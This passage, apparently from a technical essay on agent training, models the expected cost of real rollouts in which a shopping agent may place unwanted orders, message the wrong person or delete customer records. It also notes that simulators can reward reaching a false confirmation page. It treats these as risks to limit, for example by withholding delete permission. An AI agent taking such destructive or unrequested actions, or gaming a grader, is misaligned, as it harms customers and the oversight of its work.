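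Another option is to ignore the simulated confirmation page and grade the agent on what it submitted, as ClawBench does. This removes the reward for reaching a false confirmation. But the grader's criteria have to match the real shop's requirements. If they don't include the compulsory phone number, the grader will make the same mistake as the simulator.

### A budget with a rare accident

The expected cost of $N$ real rollouts is

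$$C = N\Big(c + \sum_k p_k D_k\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the cost of compute and grading per rollout, $p_k$ is the chance that a rollout causes unwanted action $k$, and $D_k$ is the damage from that action. The inputs in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Item | Chance per rollout | Damage | Expected cost per rollout | Expected cost of 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and grading | – | – | $0.50 | $500 |
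| Unwanted order that someone returns | 1% | $20 | $0.20 | $200 |
| Message to the wrong person | 0.2% | $100 | $0.20 | $200 |
| Deletion of customer records with no copy | 0.01% | $50,000 | $5.00 | $5,000 |
| Total | | | $5.90 | $5,900 |

Deletion, the rarest event, accounts for 85% of the expected cost. It is easy to overlook because about nine times in ten, a developer will finish all 1,000 rollouts without one and pay only about $900. In the remaining cases, the bill exceeds $50,000.

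A clean record is therefore poor evidence of safety. After 1,000 rollouts without a deletion, the developer can be 95% confident only that the chance of a deletion is below about 0.3% per rollout, and at that rate the expected cost would still be $150 per rollout. To show that deletions cost less than computing, the developer would need about 300,000 rollouts without a deletion, which would put the chance below 0.001%. It is much easier to give the agent an account without permission to delete records.

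Based on the table's figures, cutting the cost of computing and grading to a sixth would lower the total by only 7%, while removing the permission to delete would lower it by 85%. Blocking the final order request would save $200, because it wouldn't stop deletions, which use a different request. Replacing nine-tenths of the real rollouts with simulated ones, roughly WMRL's proportion, would save compute and reduce the expected damage by 90%.

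These figures assume that most tasks don't end in a purchase. In a live shopping task, every success places a real order that someone has to return. When the agent in the checkout example skips the phone field in 15% of attempts, it succeeds 51% of the time, so returns at $20 each would cost about $10 per rollout. Detecting the small drop in its success rate takes about 1,100 rollouts at that checkpoint, or $11,000 in returns. Looking for an error page that the simulator failed to predict takes only 19 rollouts, or about $200.
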